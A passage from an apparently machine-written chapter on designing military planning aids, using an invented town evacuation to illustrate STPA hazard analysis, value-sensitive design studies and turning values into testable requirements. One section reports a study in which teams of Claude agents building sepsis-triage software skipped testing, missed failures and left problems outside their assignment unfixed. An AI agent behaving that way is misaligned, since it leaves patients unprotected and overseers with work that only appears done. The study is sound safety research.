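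The top three rows look technical, and people outside the staff usually settle them before the brigade has a mission. The four-hour limit is probably sensible for ordinary supply runs, but in this town it removes the only route that avoids the bridge, before any officer has seen that route.

How easily a decision can be reversed depends on what people have already done to carry it out, as well as on the rules. The commander may formally change the route until the buses leave, but by then military police have taken up posts at the junctions and the drivers have learned the road. An announcement to 4,000 residents is even harder to take back, because some will start walking at once.

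The column for what a decision is based on is usually the hardest to fill in. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, suggest asking what information the operator needs for a function, where it comes from, what action follows, who receives the result, and what else could influence the action. They apply these questions to a driver using the navigation app Waze and identify problems such as missing traffic data, deliberately misleading data feeds and a lost GPS signal. For the route ranking, asking where the information comes from leads to the bridge survey.

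A full inventory for a brigade could run to hundreds of rows, and a staff can't study them all equally. It makes sense to start with irreversible decisions that could seriously hurt someone, then move to those that close off many later choices, even if they look harmless.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

An inventory lists decisions one at a time, but many accidents come from how decisions interact. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for those interactions. It assumes that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a navy pilot who fired a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, working as designed, fired a live missile from a better position instead.

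Analysts begin by naming *losses*, which can be anything of value that stakeholders would find unacceptable to lose. For the evacuation, these might be death or injury (L-1), residents still in town when the enemy arrives (L-2), and a choice of route that nobody in the headquarters can account for (L-3). STPA works for any property of a whole system, so a designer can also list the loss of human control, as in L-3, even though it is not an accident in the ordinary sense.

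A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Two examples are "the convoy is on a route that cannot carry it" (H-1) and "the commander compares routes without knowing what they have in common" (H-2). Enemy shelling is not a hazard in this sense, because the brigade does not control it. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "the convoy must stay on routes that can carry it". Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to spot in a longer list.

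The next step is to draw the *control structure*, with commands as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. Each controller, human or software, has some rule for deciding and a *process model*, its current picture of what it controls. In the evacuation, the commander directs the staff, the staff gives the aid its task and settings, and orders go down to the convoy. Rankings, briefings and radio reports come back up. The drawing does not assume that anyone obeys or that any report arrives, but it can still reveal gaps, such as an officer who has the power to stop the convoy but gets no news of the road.

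The analysts then look for *unsafe control actions*, commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the commander's release of the convoy.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The commander does not release the convoy while the road is sound and the enemy is close |
| The command itself is dangerous | The commander releases the convoy onto the northern route while the bridge cannot carry loaded buses |
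| The timing or order is wrong | The commander releases the convoy before military police have cleared the junctions |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The commander ends the evacuation after one trip, with 2,000 people still waiting |

The context must describe the true state of the world. "While the commander wrongly believes that the bridge is sound" describes a cause, and the analyst identifies causes in a later step. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst may still miss dangerous contexts within each type.

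Finally, *loss scenarios* explain how an unsafe control action could happen. A controller may break down, follow a poor rule, receive an unsafe command from someone else or have a wrong picture of the situation, which can happen when information is false, late, misread or missing. In other scenarios, a correct command has no effect, such as a diversion order that never reaches the lead driver. Beginners may get stuck at this point, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure that helps reviewers find gaps.

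### The bridge, worked through

Suppose the commander releases the convoy onto the northern route when the bridge cannot carry it. Engineers surveyed the bridge a week ago and found it sound. Since then, tanks have crossed it and flood water has weakened a pier. The engineers' database holds the survey date, but the aid imports only the result. The aid drops the hill road for being too long, ranks the northern route above the river route and shows both in green. The staff briefs both, and the commander picks the northern route after carefully comparing fuel, time and expected casualties.

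Working backwards from the commander, an analyst would find a different picture of the bridge at every point in the loop.

| Part of the loop | Its picture | What is missing | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Two routes, so one can replace the other | The fact that both use the bridge | The commander must know when all options depend on the same fact |
| Staff | The bridge is sound today | The date of the survey | The staff must be able to tell how old each decisive fact is |
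| Aid | Status "passable" | Any limit on how long the status is valid | The aid must not treat an old survey as current |
| Engineers | Sound a week ago, unknown today | News that a plan depends on their survey | The engineers must learn which plans rest on their reports |

The constraints do not specify a screen layout or an alarm. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early because designers may then overlook better ones. For instance, the staff could satisfy their constraint for this bridge by phoning the engineers, but a visible date would help with every bridge on the map.

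A more careful comparison of the two routes would not have revealed the error. Let *p* be the probability that the bridge cannot carry the buses, and let *N* and *R* be the chances that the northern and river routes succeed if it can. Both routes use the bridge, so their real chances are (1 − *p*)*N* and (1 − *p*)*R*, and whichever route is ahead stays ahead for any *p* below 1. The hill road's chance, *H*, does not depend on the bridge. If *N* is 90% and *H* is 75%, the hill road is a better choice than the northern route once *p* exceeds one in six, but the four-hour limit has already ruled it out.

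The shared bridge also makes the river route a poor backup. If a bridge has a 10% chance of being unusable, two routes that share it are both blocked 10% of the time, while two routes over separate bridges that fail independently are both blocked only 1% of the time.

### Published uses

The closest military case to the bridge example is the accident of 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed it in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, using the accident model behind STPA. Nearly all the equipment had worked as intended, although nobody has fully explained an intermittent reply from the system that identifies friendly aircraft. The F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

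The commander of the whole task force thought, with good reason, that everyone had the helicopters' flight schedules. He also flew F-16s, and the schedules were part of the orders he saw at F-16 briefings. But the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them, and the F-15 squadron had not. The commander had checked for himself, but in the one place where his belief was true. An evacuation commander could make the same mistake by asking the engineers about a different bridge.

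More recent work applies STPA to people working with autonomous machines. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used a version extended to cover coordination to study a Norwegian course for drone operators, who managed up to three drones and switched roles. Operators sometimes misread whether an instruction was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Too many alerts led them to miss cues, and they were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise. The detailed analysis covers one day's sessions, so it is better evidence that such problems occur than of how often they occur. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, applied the same extension to human pilots flying with AI wingmen.

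*From Silos to Systems* (2024) develops a guideline for using STPA on AI by applying it to three kinds of system, including a decision aid that warns clinicians when a patient may need early diagnosis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards for the most capable models must always match what the deployed model can do. On a platform like Maven, that would mean redoing part of the analysis whenever one model replaces another.

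Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, at a lower cost. They are describing their own method, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily make a system safer. None of these analyses measured whether a headquarters that mapped its planning made better decisions afterward. The main reason to map a planning aid is that mapping can find flaws that tests of single components tend to miss.

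### Errors that pass along a chain

The survey date was lost at a single hand-over, but a planning aid can have many. If a fact passes through five steps on its way to the commander, and each step keeps the fact's date and caveats 90% of the time, they arrive intact only 59% of the time. Later steps can also make an error harder to see. For example, a bus schedule calculated to the minute can make the bridge data it relies on look certain.

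People find it hard to work out afterwards which step went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had participants command a naval force in a seven-minute game. Once a minute, they divided up to five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to assign to attack, and another how many to assign to defence. Both gave imperfect advice, and players saw their score only at the end.

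Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence, and launching defenders late and gradually worked best. But after a bad game, players often kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead, which affected scores less. Parakh and Feigh think players may have blamed their losses on too little defence and held aircraft back, without considering whether they were defending in the right way. This is an inference from the players' behaviour, and the analysis covered only 26 people, all video-game players aged 18 to 39 rather than trained officers.

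Still, a staff has a harder job than these players. It waits days for a result instead of minutes, and it can rarely plan the same operation six times. If the convoy has to turn back at the bridge, the staff might lose faith in the traffic model, because the traffic jam is what everyone saw. With a map of which decisions fed into which, the staff can at least see that it should check the survey.

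Newer aids may hand the steps to a team of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team acts as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both targets, to force the agents to choose. The team had one manager agent, which split up the work, and eight coding agents.

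With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. For two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. Agents in the teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem because it was outside their own assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Across the models, it statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

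Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document with a safety lead. The document came from the manager and set out what the whole system had to achieve. The lead was a coding agent who was responsible for the complete system and could change any part of it. The lead restored testing and repair, while the document apparently made the agents more cautious in their own parts.

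The results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained the gap for only one model. A developer therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave on one task from tests of a single agent or from results on another task. The study covered only Claude models, not human staffs.

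An evacuation aid built from agents would naturally have one agent, the safety lead, check the complete plan against the division's order and the latest reports. The sepsis agents could test their software on patient records, but nobody can test the convoy plan on the real bridge until an engineer goes there. If the safety lead receives the same undated survey as everyone else, it will approve the route too. The map therefore needs to show where the safety lead gets its information and which officer answers for the result.

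### What the map leaves out

A control structure shows commands and information but generally leaves out purely physical relations such as distance. For example, two routes with separate bridges may both lie within range of the same enemy guns. The diagram would not show this, so the analysts also need an ordinary map.

STPA also identifies worst cases without estimating how likely they are. A staff can use it to find that a week-old survey could send buses onto a broken bridge, but not to decide whether the engineers should spend their last free hour on the bridge or on a possible minefield. *A System Theoretic Approach* (2021) therefore combines STPA with traditional risk assessment to help US defence programmes set risk levels. This still requires estimates of likelihood, and a staff may have no good figures for a new aid.

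Planning staffs also don't strictly follow a hierarchy. Officers help each other, swap tasks and settle things informally. Kopeikin works on extending the method to such teams in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. Another gap is that the analysis can only trace losses that someone named at the start. If nobody asks the residents what they could lose, the list may leave out separation from their families.

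Finally, people gradually stop following the procedures a map is based on. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, the crews of the radar aircraft that controlled the zone had become used to leaving helicopters with the controller for the approach route instead of handing them over at the boundary. This was efficient and seemed safe as long as helicopters stayed near the edge. The crew on duty on the day of the shootdown was new, so two experienced colleagues were on board to supervise. Leveson and colleagues record that one was on a break in the galley and the other was napping, though on a diagram they would have looked like a solid safeguard. Whoever maps a headquarters should therefore sit with the staff during an exercise and follow a single bridge report from the engineer who writes it to the commander who relies on it.

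## Finding out which values are at stake and for whom

A hazard analysis can only trace losses that someone has named. In value-sensitive design, designers ask a wider range of people what matters to them before anyone builds the software. Batya Friedman began developing the method in the 1990s, and she and her colleagues have used it mostly on civilian technology such as web browsers and medical implants. By 2006, engineers had also tried it on the interface for supervising a cruise missile in flight.

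### What counts as a value, and whose values count

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as anything that "a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea.

This definition is so broad that it includes things no design should serve. Suppose most residents of the threatened town want an unpopular minority to board the buses last. An honest survey would show that this is important to them. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) describes the philosopher Manders-Huits's objection that asking people for their values cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits, like Jacobs and Huldtgren, concludes that designers should combine the method with an explicit ethical theory.

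Friedman and colleagues would not defend the residents' wish either, because they hold that facts alone never settle what ought to happen. They ask whether moral values should override other kinds but leave the question open, so each design team has to answer it. For an evacuation aid, the law of war and medical ethics supply part of the answer, though neither determines whether cousins should travel together. The team can at least write down its commitments, for instance that boarding order depends on danger and medical need, not popularity, so that outsiders have something definite to dispute.

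The method divides stakeholders into direct ones, who use the technology, and indirect ones, who are affected by it. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) objects that the second definition, taken literally, could include everyone on earth, and notes that researchers have since narrowed it to people "significantly implicated by the technology". Researchers still decide for themselves who those people are, and their unexamined intuitions have done severe harm, often to already marginalised people.

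Designers of a planning aid can partly check those intuitions against the inventory of decisions, which has a column for whom each decision can harm. They can begin with the people who could suffer the worst harm and have the least chance of avoiding it. If they leave a group out, they should record why. A first list for the evacuation might look like this.

| Who | What they could lose | Whom designers can ask in advance |
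|---|---|---|
| Staff planners (direct) | Their own judgement; fair treatment if the plan fails | The planners |
| Convoy drivers | Their lives, if the route is wrong | Drivers on an exercise |
| Residents who can walk to a bus | Safety, home, contact with family | People who have lived through another evacuation |
| Hospital patients | Life, and care during the journey | Nurses and patients' organisations |
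| Residents who refuse to leave | Protection once the buses have gone | Relief workers and local officials |
| People living along the route | Use of the road; safety, if the enemy shells it | Mayors and police |

Enemy soldiers are missing from the table, although the plan affects them too. The law of war protects some of their interests, such as medical care for the wounded, and a legal adviser can tell the designers which ones.

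### Three investigations, repeated in turn

In a *conceptual investigation*, designers work out who the stakeholders are, which values the technology affects, what those values mean and how to trade them off. The values need careful definitions. In computing, "trust" often means an expectation that a system will perform as specified. Friedman and colleagues prefer to define trust as the belief that people who could harm you won't. The town's residents might fully expect the buses to run on time and still distrust the army because they suspect it will search the passenger list for enemy sympathisers, and improving the timetable would not ease that suspicion.

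An *empirical investigation* studies the people, using interviews, surveys, observation, experiments or documents. It can also compare what people say with what they do, since planners may sincerely tell an interviewer that they value questioning the aid and then accept its first route whenever a briefing is soon. Values are hard to discuss in the abstract, so Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO built stakeholder workshops around a concrete case, an app for people with chronic lung disease. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* advises designers to start from a value, a technology or a context of use. For a planning aid, a context such as the evacuation is probably the easiest place to start, because a nurse can say what would go wrong on a bus without knowing about software.

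In a *technical investigation*, designers study the technology itself. They ask which values its existing features support or hinder, or they develop new features to support the values they have identified. For example, an office video system that shows blurred figures protects privacy better than one with a sharp picture, but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is there.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the whole cycle with browser cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. They first worked out what informed consent requires: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. Then they checked five years of browsers against these criteria. In 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. They therefore rebuilt the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived. While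 testing the new design, they realised that their definition was incomplete, because people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and accept or decline by rote. They added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

The same cycle could run for the evacuation aid. Suppose its designers start by defining fairness as an equal chance of an early seat for everyone. They then find that the software fills the first 2,000 seats in order of arrival at the boarding points, so nearly all the residents who can't walk quickly will end up on the second trip, although nobody decided this. The designers reserve 200 early seats for these residents. In a rehearsal with volunteers, many of the reserved seats stay empty because these residents won't board without the relatives who look after them. The designers now have to reconsider their concept of fairness, which had treated each resident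 as a separate passenger.

### Speaking for people nobody can ask

The 4,000 residents can't attend a workshop while the manufacturer is designing the aid, because nobody knows yet which town it will be used for. Once the brigade does know, there may be 36 hours left, and the enemy could learn from a public consultation when the buses will leave.

Designers can ask about values in advance and leave the facts until planning begins. Long before an operation is planned, people who have been through an evacuation can explain what they minded most. Only people at the town's hospital can say how many patients need oxygen, so the aid must let the planning staff enter such facts during planning. The planning staff may also be able to consult a few people in confidence, such as the mayor or the hospital director.

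A representative can be wrong about the people they represent. A nurse from another region might put medical equipment first when the patients would rather sit beside their husbands and wives. Asking two representatives separately helps because their disagreements show the designers where they are guessing. A civil affairs officer knows a lot about residents but works for a commander with a deadline. Someone from outside the chain of command should therefore check what the officer says on the residents' behalf, though none of this amounts to their consent.

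### Verdiesen's value deliberation

Most military studies of values have been about weapons. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) used *value deliberation*, in which people rank options, discuss the values behind them and rank them again. This is meant to produce mutual understanding rather than agreement.

Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous systems. Fourteen took part, in two online sessions, and 12 gave usable answers. They worked for the Dutch defence ministry, universities, government and industry, and one came from a non-governmental organisation. About a fifth were military. Participants read a scenario in which an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers clearing a road of improvised bombs. The aircraft detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away and identifies weapons aimed at the soldiers. Before the session, participants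 listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses by acceptability. During the session, they picked the relevant values from a list of 16, discussed them and ranked the responses again.

| What the aircraft does | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers and does nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Recognises three enemy faces with 99% confidence, then asks permission | 3 | 3 |
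| Attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Recognises three enemy faces with 99% confidence, then attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The values participants marked as relevant included safety, proportionality, accountability, predictability, explainability and meaningful human control. The evidence is weak for Verdiesen's conclusion that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. Two neighbouring options swapped places, most participants said they had not meant to change anything, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. In a group of 12, one or two people changing their minds could be enough to cause the swap.

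In the discussion, military participants without a background in computer vision thought the 99% figure made the system more reliable, while an expert in the field found 99% too uncertain and the system harder to understand. A planning aid that reports 99% confidence in a bridge could divide a staff in the same way, and a designer who had consulted only officers would probably miss the disagreement.

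The top-ranked response is the closest to a decision aid, since the aircraft gives a warning and people decide what to do. But the result is at most mildly encouraging, because the participants judged a warning about an immediate attack, not a plan that a staff develops over hours. They named automation bias among the disadvantages. Nobody in the sample represented the people who live along the road.

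In the technical part of the research, Verdiesen turned to mission planning for an unarmed surveillance drone, because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon. A computer simulation checks that there is a map and suitable weather, and that the planners know the boundaries of the area of operations, a restricted zone and an electronic threat. It calculates a flight path only after these checks pass, then submits the path for approval. After the flight, people compare the actual path with the same criteria and report any violation, which they can do without understanding the drone's software.

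However, the criteria came from existing operational rules, not from the experts' discussion. For instance, the experts marked explainability as a value, but none of the three flight restrictions corresponds to it. The project therefore demonstrates the empirical and technical investigations separately, but does not show that people's stated values changed a design.

### A survey with a limited budget

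People tend to call every value important when asked about each one separately. In a *participatory value evaluation*, they choose between options with a budget too small to buy them all. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues used this method with 1,980 Australians between March and May 2023, weighting the answers to match the population by age, gender and education (*Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, 2024). *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider project, in which engineers, lawyers, ethicists and representatives of non-governmental organisations helped to choose the machines, values and design features before the survey.

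Each participant improved two machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. They could afford at most about a quarter of the available features. UNSW Canberra explains that a cost meter went into the red when they spent too much.

The submarine could already detonate a mine on its own when it was 99% certain. Participants moved sliders to add human control, sensors, batteries or Australian-made parts. On human control, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous and 61% required it to ask permission when it was less than 99% certain. Another 6% always required permission, and 1% also wanted hourly monitoring.

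For the drone, which participants were told hit the intended target in 98% of cases, they chose whole features.

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

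Before the tasks, 33% of participants had said they did not support autonomous technology that can detect and strike a target, but three quarters of them would drop their objection if the technology did this better than people. In their written reasons, many participants thought human control mattered less for a machine deep underwater, where a mistake would probably hurt nobody, than for a drone carrying bombs over places where people live. One participant wanted to be sure that the supposed attackers were not "a party boat or something".

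Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues would have misread participants' choices if they had counted them without considering the reasons behind them. The researchers had offered video recordings mainly as a form of accountability, but many participants wanted them for checking the facts or improving the drone. The researchers had also treated human control as valuable in itself, while participants usually wanted it to prevent mistakes or to make sure that someone was accountable.

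The 28% figure depends on what the feature cost, what else was on offer and the stated accuracy of 98%, so it doesn't measure how many Australians want people involved in bombing decisions. The two tasks also differed in too many ways to compare their numbers directly. The participants were judging machines meant to defend Australia, so their position differed from that of people living beneath those machines.

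The results are even less informative about planning aids. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), on public attitudes in nine countries, distinguishes how lethal a military system is from how much it decides by itself. A planning aid decides little by itself, but its advice may still lead to deaths. Neither Australian task combined low autonomy with potential lethality or covered problems specific to advice, such as a commander not examining a route because of how the aid ranked it.

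Designers could adapt the method by replacing money with time. Suppose a staff has 60 minutes before the briefing and four tasks that would take 115 minutes in total: checking the bridge (30), studying the hill road (40), asking the hospital about its patients (20) and reseating families together (25). Planners, drivers and evacuees could each choose how to use the hour and explain why. The designers would then know which of these tasks the aid most needs to speed up.

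### Whether the answer can be no

Critics of military value-sensitive design suspect that a design method will always produce a design, whether or not one is needed. Friedman and colleagues partly answer this by quoting the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that technologists ask how to make things safe where a simple man would ask, "Do we need these things?" A conceptual investigation can therefore include that question.

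In practice, a study can easily leave out the choice to reject a system altogether. Verdiesen let participants reject every option, and they ranked this last both times, but nearly all of them worked on autonomous weapons or something close to them. The Australian tasks asked only how to improve each machine. About 9% of participants left all four of the submarine's sliders alone, which could mean that they objected to it, that their sliders didn't work, or that they weren't taking the survey seriously. The clearest refusal in either project came from Verdiesen's colleagues, whose discomfort led the team to change its example.

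Refusal is a real possibility only if someone with the power to cancel the project asks whether to go ahead before signing the contract, and asks again after each round of investigation. An army can also refuse part of a planning aid. For example, it might buy software that calculates bus loads but decline the module that ranks residents by priority.

A related worry is that consultation makes a weapon look legitimate. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that embedding citizens' values in a technology should increase its acceptance, and the Australian government funded their work through a defence research centre. They reply that armed forces in a democracy act on behalf of citizens, who should therefore have a say in what those forces use. This is a good reason to consult citizens, but consulting them doesn't make the resulting weapon acceptable. The public can accept a bad weapon,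 especially if the questions covered only minor features such as its batteries. One fair test is whether the sponsor publishes the objections along with the results and can point to something it changed or dropped because of them.

### Umbrello's modified method

Machine learning creates two further problems for the original method. People may not be able to tell how a system learned what it does, and a system that keeps learning may stop embodying the values its designers built in. Umbrello and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel therefore make three changes. Designers take norms from existing principles of "AI for social good" and derive more specific requirements from them. They distinguish values the design should promote from values it must respect, so that the technology does some good as well as avoiding harm. They also continue the process throughout the system's life, watching for unintended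 effects and redesigning the system if necessary. The process includes context analysis, value identification, design requirements and prototyping, which Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate with a contact-tracing app for COVID-19.

The evacuation aid is meant to promote one value, getting people out alive, and must respect others, including the residents' privacy. It needs names, addresses and medical conditions to assign seats, and anyone hunting for suspects could use the same list. If designers only weighed privacy against other benefits, a large enough gain in intelligence could justify reusing the list. Treating privacy as a value the design must respect limits what the army may do with the list, however useful it is.

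The social-good principles suit an evacuation aid better than a weapon, and they don't specify whom designers should consult. In 2019 Umbrello proposed that the design of autonomous weapons draw mainly on the values of military stakeholders, partly to make the weapons more socially acceptable. It is hard to see why the public would accept a weapon more readily because soldiers' values had shaped it.

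### When values conflict

The distinction between promoting and respecting does not help when two values of the same kind conflict. For example, leaving at night would conceal the evacuation better, but leaving at dawn would be safer for the patients. Van den Hoven and colleagues call a situation with more obligations than anyone can meet *moral overload*, and see it as a stimulus for innovation. The evacuation needs two trips anyway, so the staff could send healthy residents at night and patients at dawn. This would remove most of the conflict but create a smaller one, because some families would be separated for several hours.

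Sometimes no redesign will satisfy everyone. In the Australian survey, participants' preferences for the drone fell into three groups. Nobody in the largest group (58% of the sample) chose human-assisted decision making, while almost everyone in the smallest (19%) did. Averaging these two groups would suggest a preference for moderate human assistance, which hardly anyone in either had expressed. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that some of these conflicts may never be overcome. More research can describe such a disagreement, but a person with authority still has to decide and give reasons. For a planning aid, that person should be the commander wherever the choice depends on the operation, so the designers should leave those choices open.

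### Working in secret

Consulting people repeatedly requires giving them continued access to the system, which armies often can't do. The values in a military system may depend on thresholds, such as the confidence level required before the software marks a road as safe, and these may be classified. Procurement also takes so long that the people who did the first conceptual work may have changed jobs before there is anything to test.

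Designers can partly work around secrecy by discussing invented cases, or by meeting separately with groups that hold different security clearances. Discussing a fictional town and its bridge reveals nothing secret, and a former evacuee can do it as well as any officer. But people who have only discussed a fictional case can't tell whether the finished software respects what they asked for. Someone with a clearance and no stake in the contract would have to test the real system against the values those people named, and could then report publicly which ones it fails to respect without revealing its thresholds.

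## Turning values into requirements that can be checked

Once designers know what residents, drivers and planners care about, they have to turn those values into statements that a tester can find true or false. An instruction such as "the aid must protect civilians" is too vague to test, because programmers could read it in many ways and the manufacturer could claim to have followed it whatever the software did.

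### The value hierarchy

The usual tool for turning values into requirements is the *value hierarchy*, which Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable. Norms are in the middle and spell out what it means to pursue or respect a value in a particular context. The design requirements for the product are at the bottom.

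Designers have to decide what they mean by a value before they write norms for it. Van de Poel finds three meanings of privacy in the literature: that information stays secret, that people control who gets it, or that it goes only where people would find it appropriate. Each meaning leads to different software for the evacuation aid. Secrecy would mean collecting as little about each resident as possible. Control would mean asking residents who may see their medical details. Under the third meaning, a nurse on the bus could see that a patient needs oxygen, but the intelligence section could not.

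Each step down then needs a stated reason, because the lower level does not follow logically from the one above. Verdiesen sets out van de Poel's tests for the two steps. A norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and also a sufficient one. A requirement must be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and how to achieve it. Here is one chain for the bridge, with invented numbers:

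- **Value:** civilian safety.
- **Norm:** the staff does not send residents along a road on the strength of outdated information. The reason is that roads and bridges change quickly in a war, and the passengers have no way to check them.
- **Requirement:** every route shows the age of its data, and data older than 48 hours blocks ranking until a named officer accepts it. The reason for 48 hours is that the engineers think flood water could seriously weaken a pier in about two days. The officer is there because old data may be perfectly good for a quiet road.

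The bridge survey was a week (168 hours) old, so this rule would have stopped the aid from ranking either the northern or the river route.

Designers can also work upwards from a requirement by asking, in van de Poel's words, "For the sake of what are these striven for?" For example, they could ask this about the aid's preset limit of four hours per route. The manufacturer might answer that the limit keeps supply drivers from getting too tired. For the evacuation, the staff could address that concern by putting a second driver on each bus, so driver fatigue would not be a reason to hide the hill road.

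Most published hierarchies for military systems do not include numerical requirements. Umbrello starts from distinction, the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians, and works down to requirements such as "model validation" and "adversarial testing". Verdiesen starts from accountability and derives a screen that shows the variables behind a weapon's decision, such as the percentages of collateral damage in different attacks. Both are illustrations without a pass mark, so a developer could run one easy test and say the model had been validated.

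### Requirements for the evacuation aid

The table applies the method to five values. All the numbers are invented, and a real staff would need its own reasons for each.

| Value | Norm | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian safety | Do not send residents along a road on outdated information | Every route shows the age of its data; data older than 48 hours blocks ranking until a named officer accepts it | Testers load 40 surveys of known age; the aid blocks every one older than 48 hours |
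| Safety of the force | Do not expose drivers and escorts to a known threat without the commander's knowledge | The aid lists every reported threat within 5 km of a route, and the minutes the convoy spends in range | Testers put 30 threats on the map; all 30 appear, with times correct to within 5 minutes |
| Accountability | Someone in the headquarters can explain each judgement that could wreck the plan | Each such judgement links to its source and to one named officer; no officer has more than 5 | An inspector picks 5 at random; each officer explains theirs within 10 minutes, without the manufacturer's help |
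| Planners' own judgement | Planners form a view before they see the aid's | The ranking stays hidden until 2 planners have each entered a preferred route and a reason | Testers try to open the ranking early in 20 attempts; all 20 fail |
| Residents' privacy | Use the passenger list only for the evacuation | 6 named people can open the list; the aid deletes it 72 hours after the last bus arrives | Someone without permission tries to open it; after 72 hours, an inspector searches the backups |

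Even a badly chosen number has some use, because people can argue with it. An engineer who thinks 48-hour-old data is far too old for a bridge under tank traffic can say so and propose a limit of 12 hours. The engineer would probably have accepted "the aid shall use timely data" without objecting.

### Meeting the requirement and missing the value

A simple way to test a requirement is to look for a case that satisfies it but violates the norm above it. Suppose engineers survey the bridge and a tank column crosses it the next morning. The survey is 30 hours old when the staff plans the convoy, so the 48-hour rule allows the aid to rank the route, and the buses set out on outdated information. The rule uses the survey's age as a stand-in for whether anything has happened to the bridge since. The designers could add that any report of heavy traffic, flooding or shelling near a bridge cancels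 its survey at once.

The human part of the rule can fail too. If the aid blocks 60 roads on a busy night, the named officer may accept all 60 in two minutes. The tester would find nothing wrong, because every acceptance carries a name. A stricter limit of 12 hours would produce more blocks and probably more careless acceptances.

Requirements meant to protect planners' own judgement are especially easy to meet without protecting it. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, suggests that a system that supports users' freedom to decide should always reveal the available options, give information about rival options and show the pros and cons of each. The software that advised Major Mahomes could have done all of this, and Mahomes might still have skipped the third option.

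A requirement written for one setting may also be wrong for another. Verdiesen compares military drones flying over deserted country with 300 drones flying in formation above a full football stadium. A distance that is safe in one setting may not be safe in the other.

For these reasons, van de Poel wants designers to test prototypes for the value itself, both when people use the product as intended and when they don't. Umbrello proposes trials of autonomous weapons that start very small and grow, as drug trials do. A tester can confirm at a desk that a planning aid blocks old surveys, but someone has to watch a staff use the aid under time pressure, ideally with planted errors in its advice, to find out whether the block makes anyone look at the bridge.

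### When requirements conflict

Suppose two requirements conflict: the evacuation should finish well before the enemy arrives, and the staff should have time to think. The enemy may arrive in 36 hours. Preparing the buses and boarding points takes 5 hours and the two trips take 14, so each plan finishes 19 hours after the staff stops studying it.

| Plan | Hours of study | Evacuation complete | Hours in hand before the enemy |
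|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | Hour 20 | 16 |
| Checked | 4 | Hour 23 | 13 |
| Thorough | 10 | Hour 29 | 7 |

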